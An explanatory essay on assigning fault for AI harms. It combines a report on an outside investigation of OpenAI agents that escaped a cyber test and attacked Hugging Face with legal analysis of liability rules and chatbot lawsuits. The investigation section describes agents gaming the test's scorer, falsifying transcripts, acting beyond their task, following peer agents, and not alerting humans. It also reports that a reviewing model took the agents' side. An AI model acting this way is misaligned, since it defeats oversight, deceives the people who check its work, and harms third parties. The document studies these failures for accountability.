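Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what OpenAI showed them. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their main records were the agents' messages and transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

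| Visit in 2026 | Records available | What the visit added |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then 285, and all 1.2 million entries on the main message board | A first draft, with no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts | Approximate times for the agents' actions, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A nearly complete chronology, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

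The way OpenAI chose the transcripts greatly affected how much of the activity they covered. It selected the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later estimated that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it simply searched for every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 and probably identified the agent behind six more. They estimate that their final records included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

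The investigators would have missed the falsified transcripts if they had published after the second visit. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they can't rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to spot.

The investigators were in the opposite position to the librarian, who can ask her chatbot anything but can't read its records. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. The investigators couldn't query the internal model at all, and OpenAI told them that it had locked its own researchers out of it too.

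The investigators worked on the premises but finished the report elsewhere, where they could no longer consult the transcripts. In several footnotes, they concede that they weren't sure which agent had written a passage, or whether an agent had carried out what it planned.

### What the agents were apparently trying to do

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. In July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test.

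The investigators base this conclusion partly on 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI classifier found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they consider the two motives hard to tell apart. They are probably right to emphasize the scorer, but the evidence doesn't show that answers were unimportant.

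In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, although it had drawn on the outside investigation and both teams had access to raw reasoning. Investigators can describe the same agents' aims differently even when they have very good records.

The transcripts also showed that the agents were mistaken about the scorer, which nobody could have inferred from the attack itself. The agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and they put enormous effort into getting round this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never installed such a check. The agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks, so their mistake seems to have caused much of what followed.

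Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the same. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

### Why written reasoning is not a full causal account

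These transcripts are better evidence than an explanation a chatbot gives afterwards, because the agents wrote their reasoning while they worked. The agents also wrote openly about cheating, and the investigators found no sign that they had doctored their reasoning to fool the scorer. Still, a stated reason may not have caused the action. To test whether the supposed transcript check mattered, an experimenter would have to tell new copies of the model that no such check existed and see whether they still attacked. The investigators couldn't do this without access to the model.

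A stated reason can also leave the more important question unanswered. Agents wrote that they wanted to help their peers, sometimes even if it meant failing their own tasks, but this didn't explain why they gave so much weight to requests from agents they didn't know. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company trains its models to work together in some settings, which could explain it, but the outside investigation did not cover training.

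OpenAI examined its training records and found cases in which training had rewarded an agent for cheating or tampering with its surroundings. In one training run that contributed to the research model, out-of-bounds probing became more frequent as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind rose sharply. These rewards are a plausible cause, and OpenAI gives more evidence for this explanation than it gave for its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery. But the evidence is still a correlation, and the company doesn't report retraining the model without those rewards.

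OpenAI's strongest causal evidence comes from a test it built to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. The result is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, it doesn't show which mattered. It also identifies something that might have prevented the attack, but doesn't explain why the model was inclined to attack.

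Wijk and colleagues are also less sure of their conclusions than they would be about an incident small enough to investigate by hand. They had far more text than three people could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. Sol made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had hidden a malicious change to Hugging Face's code behind a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have detected any.

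### Agents, test design and containment

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which left out much of what an outsider would need to assign fault.

| Question | Did Wijk and colleagues examine it? |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and with what instructions? | Yes |
| What did the agents do, and for what apparent reasons? | Yes |
| Did the design of the test contribute? | Yes, at OpenAI's request |
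| How did the behaviour arise in training? | No |
| Were the safeguards adequate? | No |
| Did OpenAI investigate and respond properly? | No |

The agents carried out the attack, and nobody at OpenAI told them to. That answers part of the causal question, but people chose the training, the test and the controls, so blaming only the agents would repeat the mistake of treating the computer as the culprit, which Nissenbaum warned about.

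The benchmark strongly influenced the agents' behavior. OpenAI found that 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. The benchmark's makers hadn't intended to include impossible tasks, though they estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the required way. OpenAI chose to use the benchmark, launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and allowed some of them to run for days.

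The case against OpenAI is strongest on containment, because the company had several warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
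- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board. OpenAI began to shut the tests down only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several warning signs. In OpenAI's defence, the agents got out in July through a different, previously unknown flaw. The company also writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board at the time. But some of its staff had seen the board, and a company can arrange for such observations to reach those leaders. After the discoveries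 of 5 July, OpenAI could hardly call another escape during the same test unforeseeable.

Other parties also contributed. The internal service ran on another company's software, which had undiscovered flaws, some users had left their Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face's own systems had weaknesses. OpenAI is still at fault, because its controls should have kept the agents from reaching any of them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told reporters that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. His statement is a reason to reject an accusation of sabotage, but it doesn't rule out carelessness.

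Most of the facts about the warnings are admissions in OpenAI's own report, so they are fairly credible. However, the report doesn't explain why the staff on call let the June run continue or what they knew when they decided, and the outside investigators had no mandate to ask.

### Who paid, who chose the records and who could publish

Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom a company hires, from third-party auditors, whom it doesn't. OpenAI also had CrowdStrike check its main findings, and CrowdStrike was clearly an external auditor, since OpenAI had retained it to assist the company's lawyers. METR's team doesn't fit either category. It took no payment, but it worked by invitation, under terms it had agreed with OpenAI. It also accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, which METR estimated were worth about $400,000. The credits were for the analysis and weren't a fee, but no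 outside team could easily have done the same work without them.

OpenAI set the dates under investigation and supplied every dataset. The investigators could request more data, but they couldn't search the company's systems. Their best protection was the right to describe what was missing. In early August they offered to proceed with incomplete records, provided they could state the limitations clearly, and OpenAI accepted. After their next draft reported that most of the relevant activity was missing, OpenAI invited them back to see a much fuller set of records. The prospect of the investigators publishing that limitation may have encouraged the company to make time for this.

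OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, so the authors paraphrased others. The two sides agreed on wording to mark the redactions, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The marks are useful because they show readers where something is missing. One marked gap covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which anyone looking for the cause would particularly want to know.

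The company also commented on drafts, and Wijk and colleagues changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is a reason to trust them, though readers can't tell which passages would have been different without this pressure.

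Before this investigation, METR had called for outside inquiries into root causes as well as events. Investigators would examine whether misbehaviour could be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while narrower ones could provide basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was one of the narrower ones. A fuller inquiry would need access to the training records and the June decisions, which an investigator who works by invitation can't insist on seeing.

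## How courts and regulators assign liability without a full explanation

A court can order a company to produce records that the company would not show an invited investigator. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian news report from tv3.lt, reports that he accuses the company of knowingly testing experimental technology without the safeguards and monitoring that public safety required. OpenAI replied that it had worked thoroughly and openly to correct its models' behaviour, and that the suit singles it out for a problem all the major AI laboratories face. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask for records of the decision to let the June test run continue. The state won't have to explain why the agents attacked, because the accusation concerns what people at OpenAI did and failed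 to do.

Civil courts don't require a complete explanation of an accident. In the United States and Canada, a claimant (the person who sues) usually has to show only that her account is more likely true than not. Judges and lawmakers have also found ways to help claimants when the defendant holds most of the evidence.

### What the claimant has to prove

The usual claim against someone careless is negligence, which requires the claimant to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused her damage. If a vendor skipped a safety test, for instance, she must show that the test would probably have revealed the fault and that a careful vendor would then have fixed it. She doesn't need to know which part of the network produced the harmful answer.

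Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation even if it took all reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. California's Supreme Court made this easier in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978). If the claimant shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

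Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, under a rule known as *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the English case Byrne v. Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window onto a man in the street. The man couldn't say what had happened inside, but the court inferred negligence because barrels seldom fall out of windows unless somebody is careless, and the dealer controlled the building. The claimant generally has to show that such accidents rarely happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused this one, and that the claimant didn't cause it.

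In Ybarra v. Spangard (1944), California's Supreme Court extended the rule to cases with several possible wrongdoers. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and, because he had been unconscious, couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The court allowed the inference of negligence against everyone who had been in charge of him, so each of them had to explain their conduct.

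The librarian is in a similar position with her vendor and host, but the rule fits chatbots poorly. Language models make mistakes even when their vendors are careful, so one wrong answer is little evidence of negligence. The vendor, host, deployer and user also share control over what the chatbot writes. The inference of negligence would be stronger if a chatbot showed one customer another customer's private conversation, which a carefully run service should almost never do.

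Compulsory disclosure can provide evidence for any of these claims. In the United States, where lawyers call it discovery, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath before trial. This amounts to outside-the-box access that a judge can enforce. Courts in much of continental Europe have traditionally ordered far less disclosure.

| Legal tool | What the claimant must show | Does the mechanism matter? |
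|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty, a lack of care, damage, and a link between the carelessness and the damage | Only as far as necessary to show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm |
| Strict product liability | A defect, damage, and a link between them | Only as far as necessary to show the defect; its origin inside the system may stay unknown |
| *Res ipsa loquitur* | An accident that rarely happens without negligence, the defendant's control, and no fault of her own | No, because the inference takes the place of an explanation |
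| Compulsory disclosure | In the US, that the material is relevant; under new EU rules, that her claim is plausible | No, though the documents may reveal it |

### The EU's new rules for defective products

American courts still have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If judges agree, strict product liability won't apply. In October 2026 the company again argued that ChatGPT is not a product, in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

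The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes this uncertainty by defining software as a product, though it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the original date of 9 December. The old rules cover only products launched before 9 December, so a correction in May 2026 changed the date to bring products launched on that day under the new rules.

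The directive works through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Member states can't make the protection generally stricter or weaker, but their laws can differ on some points, including one of the manufacturer's defences.

Silent updates may cause disputes about the starting date. Placing a product on the market means making it available for the first time, so a vendor could claim that a chatbot launched in 2025 stays under the old rules however often the vendor updates it. A claimant could reply that a large enough update makes it a new product. The Directive offers some support for that reply, because a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period in which injured people can claim.

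The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used professionally. The librarian's readers therefore can't use it to claim for forty unanswered questions about elections, and neither can someone who only loses money on bad advice.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. People whose losses fall outside the product rules have to rely on national law, without the proposed disclosure orders or presumption.

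### A wrong answer about a painkiller

Suppose that in 2027 a pharmacy chain launches a chatbot under its own name, built on a vendor's closed-weight model. A customer who takes blood thinners asks whether he can add ibuprofen. The chatbot tells him that he can, with no warning, and he ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether the fault lies in the model's training, the chain's system prompt or a recent update. Under the Directive, his claim would proceed like this:

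1. He checks that the rules apply. The chatbot is software, it went on the market after the starting date, and he has suffered a personal injury.
2. He chooses whom to sue. The chain counts as a manufacturer because it put its name on the chatbot. The vendor is liable too if its model, as a component, made the chatbot defective. If the vendor is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative there may also be liable.
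3. He asks for evidence under Article 9. He first has to make his claim plausible, for example with the saved conversation, his hospital records and a few repeats of the question. The court can then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence they hold, such as their logs, the instructions that reached the model and their tests on drug interactions. It must keep the order necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
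4. He shows that the chatbot was defective, which means that it lacked the safety people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. It must also do so if the chatbot broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
5. He connects the defect with his injury. Once he has established the defect, the court presumes the connection if the damage is typical of it. Bleeding is a well-known risk of this combination of medicines.
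6. If he still can't prove the defect or the connection, the court must presume what is missing on two conditions: technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and he shows that what he can't prove is likely.

A claimant might have trouble calling a fluent but wrong answer an "obvious malfunction", so he would probably depend on the companies' documents or on the presumption that can apply when a defect is only likely. How much that presumption helps may vary by country. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so without it a likely defect would not be enough. In Ireland, claimants only have to show that something is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little.

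The companies can rebut each presumption without anyone having to understand the network. The chain's log might show that the chatbot gave a warning, which the customer cropped out of his screenshot. A doctor might testify that the customer was already bleeding before he took the ibuprofen.

A company can also avoid liability by proving one of several defences, such as that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is objective, so a vendor that never tested for drug interactions can't rely on its own ignorance. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify it. A company normally has a defence if the defect arose after the product's launch, but not if its own software update caused it. Terms of service can't exclude liability to the injured person, though a court may reduce his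 compensation if he was partly at fault.

As the maker of a component, the vendor can also escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the chain's chatbot or from the chain's instructions. If the chain had told the model to leave out warnings, a record of the system prompt might be enough to prove this.

The customer doesn't have to settle that dispute himself. The librarian couldn't choose between the training world and the filter world because a verdict against one company cleared the other. Here, if the court finds both the chain and the vendor liable, it can hold each liable for the full amount, so the customer can be compensated before anyone has established the precise cause. Whichever company pays can then try to recover money from the other.

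The duty to disclose applies only to evidence that a defendant has. A vendor that deletes its logs after a week, or never runs a test that might reveal a defect, may have nothing to hand over, and it isn't clear that a court would treat this as a failure to disclose. The customer could still argue that the lack of records makes his case excessively difficult to prove, but he would have to show that a defect was likely with less evidence.

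### Paying for harm that somebody else caused

Presumptions can make a company pay for harm it didn't cause. Suppose 100 people with internal bleeding sue over the same kind of advice. The advice caused the bleeding in 60 of them, and the other 40 would have bled anyway. If each claimant has to prove the cause and only 15 of the 60 can, the other 45 victims get no compensation. If courts instead presume that the advice caused the bleeding in all 100 cases, and the companies can rebut 30 of the 40 false claims, all 60 victims get compensation, but the companies also pay 10 people whose bleeding the advice didn't cause.

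That result is better overall, but it depends on how well the defendants can investigate. If they could rebut only five of the false claims, they would wrongly pay 35 people. They might also respond by withdrawing a chatbot that helps far more people than it harms.

The usual argument for placing the burden on manufacturers is that they know more about their products than the people who get hurt. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* makes this argument for the Directive's disclosure rules, which shift some of the investigation to those best placed to do it. A vendor can also reduce the risk before anyone is injured and spread the cost of claims over all its customers.

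This reply is convincing when applied to the vendor, which may not be able to explain its network but can keep the snapshot, rerun the customer's question hundreds of times, and compare the results with and without the latest update. It is weaker for the pharmacy chain, which faces the same presumptions but can't look inside the vendor's service. The chain can try to secure access to records in its contract, though a small deployer may lack the bargaining power. But the chain chose to put its name on a product it couldn't examine, so it seems fairer for the chain to bear the cost than the customer.

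### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

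In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, but alleged nothing about the chatbot's design or what Air Canada knew. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

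The airline chatbot case was easy to decide because only one company dealt with the customer, and anyone could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's written policy. Whether another firm had supplied the software made no difference to the customer. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it harder for a deployer to blame its vendor. The decision is less useful when there is no written standard to compare the answer with, or when the defendant disputes that the answer caused the harm.

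### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Causation was much harder to establish in the case Megan Garcia brought in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users converse with invented characters. She sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbots' human-like design and the lack of proper age checks made the service dangerous for children, and that the defendants knew it.

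In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a plaintiff's claims about a chatbot's design and warnings to go forward. The National Law Review reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for the defence side, describes that question as still open. These accounts are closer than they seem, because the judge accepted that the service was a product as far as the claims concerned its design, but was deciding only whether the case could continue. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

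At that stage, judges assume a claimant's allegations are true, so the court tested no evidence from inside the company. The parties then settled before the court ruled on the merits. A settlement can compensate a family, but this one produced no public finding on whether the design was defective, what the company knew, or whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, bring claims including strict liability and negligence against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025). They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent through lasting memory, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant encouragement to keep talking.

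Much of the parents' case about design rests on OpenAI's published rules for its models. The parents say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, they allege, OpenAI told it to let users who raised the subject feel heard and never to leave the conversation, but also not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025 the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content and asked for extra care instead. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that the May 2024 rules contradicted each other.

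The earlier rule helps the parents argue that OpenAI could have prevented the harm, since it had already used a stricter design. OpenAI could reply that ending the conversation may turn away someone looking for help. The parents also point out that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April, after the second change. This is weaker evidence, because his use might have grown anyway and because a written rule doesn't show when or how the model itself changed. OpenAI's training records and test results could show when and how it changed.

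As evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, the parents cite the company's own monitoring software. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they say it flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. If these figures are right, OpenAI's system detected the danger repeatedly. The figures don't show that any employee saw the flags, but the company could have arranged for someone to see them. Discovery could establish what the software was set up to do after a flag and how often it raised false alarms.

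The parents also allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week so that it could release GPT-4o before a Google product. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from another user's case, quotes an employee who said the company planned its launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Such claims are only allegations until a court hears the evidence. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update about two weeks after Adam died, so its admissions about that update help the Raines less than they may seem to.

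OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer, quoted by TechSpot, it blames Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product and says its terms forbid users to seek advice on self-harm. It also says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company adds that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and says it has given the transcripts to the court.

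The hundred referrals and the harmful replies the parents quote could both be real, so the court will need the whole record. The argument that this use was unforeseeable looks weak if OpenAI had written rules for exactly these conversations. But the parents still have to show that a different design would probably have saved their son, which may be the hardest part of their case.

Disclosure can burden families as well as companies. OpenAI reportedly asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case*. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment". The EU Directive also lets defendants request evidence, but they must show that they need it, and courts must keep such requests proportionate.

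The case was still pending in the autumn of 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with eleven other suits in February, which OpenAI supported and Matthew Raine opposed. The order paused all twelve until a judge took over the group, and nobody could ask the court to force disclosure in the meantime. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the claimants' lead lawyers in August. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

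### What public authorities can demand

Governments can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. On 14 October 2026, eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. To prove this, a state has to compare OpenAI's statements with how its products behaved and what the company knew. It does not have to show whether the harmful answers came from training, instructions or something else.

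The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, so a vendor's postmortem can be used as evidence against it. A vendor that publishes nothing avoids this only until a court or regulator orders it to disclose the same facts.

In the European Union, the AI Act gives the Commission such powers over general-purpose models, a category that includes the large language models behind most chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce them with fines. The Commission's AI Office does most of the work:

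- Under Article 91, the Commission can require a vendor to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, along with any other information necessary to check whether it is complying.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can demand access through the vendor's service or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts.
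- Under Article 93, the Commission can require a vendor to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Under the EU AI Act, a vendor that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR's investigators had no power to penalize OpenAI for doing either. Vendors have until August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for models that were on the market before August 2025.

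The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce its requests for information, and the Commission must protect the trade secrets it receives, so it may have asked a vendor for information without outsiders knowing. These powers also don't provide compensation to anyone. The Commission investigates whether a vendor has broken the Act, but a vendor can comply with every duty in it and still sell a model that gives someone a dangerous answer.

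The Act requires vendors to give businesses and public bodies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. If the library counts as the provider of its chatbot, it can complain to the AI Office that its vendor has not provided this information. The complaint would have to state the facts and the duty that the vendor allegedly broke. The librarian could attach her 200 questions and answers without having to prove why the model refused.

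## Steps open to researchers, deployers and vendors

The librarian can learn something about her vendor without waiting for a regulator, because most vendors publish version names, release notes and safety test results. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked whether an outsider can use this material to identify the system she is dealing with. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine vendors and seven hosts.

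### What vendors disclose now

The scorecard has 29 questions about each vendor and four more that apply only to hosts. One of the 29 is whether customers can select a version that won't change. A vendor can score up to 37 points. The average was 16.4, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| What the vendor provides | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
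| A change log or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a fixed snapshot that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that its general model names currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| Notes on changes relevant to safety, such as new filters | 2 of 9 |
| The name of the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that it serves the model it tested | 0 of 9 |

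A version name may not identify the model that is running. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers can select a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which the document doesn't link to either name. Anthropic is the only vendor that names the snapshot it tested. But some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, and customers can't verify that the named snapshot is the one answering them. If the librarian's vendor published equal refusal rates for A and B, she couldn't tell whether those rates applied to the system that refused her questions.

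One person scored all the vendors, and a co-author checked the evidence behind each score but didn't score them independently. The paper also gives two different counts, three and four, of the vendors that describe changes in the behaviour of existing models. A gap of two or three points between vendors therefore means little, especially as the total combines items as different as retirement notices and safety tests. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. They also stress that the scorecard measures what vendors publish, so a low score isn't evidence of misconduct.

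The terms of service at six of the nine vendors may discourage independent testing. Cohere forbids benchmarking, although it earned the largest share of the points available to it. The other five restrict the use of their services for competing products, and a cautious researcher might worry that this covers published comparisons. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university or a library.

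### What researchers can report

The checklist from Michaelov and colleagues has three questions, and a researcher has to justify each answer:

1. Does a main claim depend on how the model behaves in general, beyond the occasions she tested?
2. If so, has she clearly identified the system, does she know that it is stable, and can other people test it?
3. Does she have enough information about the model for the kind of claim she is making?

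If the librarian claims only that the chatbot refused forty questions on a certain day, she can answer "no" to the first question, and the other two don't apply. If she claims that the chatbot refuses questions about A more often, she has to answer "yes" to the first question and almost certainly "no" to the second, because of the versioning problem. Under the checklist, this is acceptable if she has a strong justification, such as that the public uses this service and no substitute would do. On the third question, a careful analysis of the chatbot's answers may be enough to support a claim of bias, but explaining the bias would require information about the model's design, including its training data.

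Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, ask researchers who use models like these to report the exact version, the prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the software and the date. They warn that the model behind a name containing "latest" can change without notice. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) has similar requirements and adds the quantization level, but acknowledges that commercial services may not disclose everything a researcher needs. To help establish who is at fault, the librarian should also record which host she used and any instructions or filters the library added.

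Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also want researchers to repeat their tests and report how much the results vary. They would count a replication as successful if it falls within a margin fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original average. Suppose the librarian asks her hundred questions about A five times and gets 40, 38, 43, 41 and 38 refusals. The average is 40 and the standard deviation is about 2.1, so any later result from 36 to 44 would count. A result of 25 would not, but it wouldn't prove that she had made a mistake, because the vendor might have changed the service since her test. She should also publish which questions the chatbot refused each time, because the total can stay at 40 even when the chatbot refuses different questions.

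### A graded statement about blame

A researcher can follow all this advice and still word her conclusion too strongly. "The vendor censors A's politics" is a claim about who caused the refusals and why, and 200 answers can't support it. She could instead state how far her evidence goes, using the five-grade scale below, which is a suggestion and not an established standard. In the invented example, an independent auditor eventually traces the refusals to the host's filter.

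| Grade | Evidence needed | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour observed | Repeated, matched questions, with the date, version and settings | "From 1 to 5 June, the library's chatbot refused about 40 of 100 questions on A's elections and 3 of 100 on B's." |
| Change dated | The same test before and after, and a measure of ordinary variation | "Refusals about A rose from about 4% to 40% between our tests of 8 and 15 May. We don't know what changed." |
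| Component located | A test that changes one component and leaves the others alone | "The refusals stopped when the auditor switched off the host's filter and returned when she switched it on. They depend on the filter." |
| Cause established | A record of the change, and a test that reverses only that change | "A rule that the host added to its filter on 12 May caused the rise. When the auditor removed this rule alone, refusals fell to 4%." |
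| Fault supported | Evidence of what the party controlled, what it knew or should have known, and what reasonable care required | "The host's own test on 11 May showed that the rule blocked ordinary questions about elections. The host released it anyway, against its written policy. This supports a finding of fault." |

An outsider who can only query the model will usually get no further than the first or second grade. Comparing the vendor's own service with the host's can sometimes show which company is responsible, but not which component.

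An investigation does not have to reach the grades in order. CrowdStrike traced DeepSeek-R1's refusals to the model's weights without dating any change. OpenAI's admissions about GPT-4o are stronger evidence that the company was at fault than that its explanation of what went wrong in training is correct.

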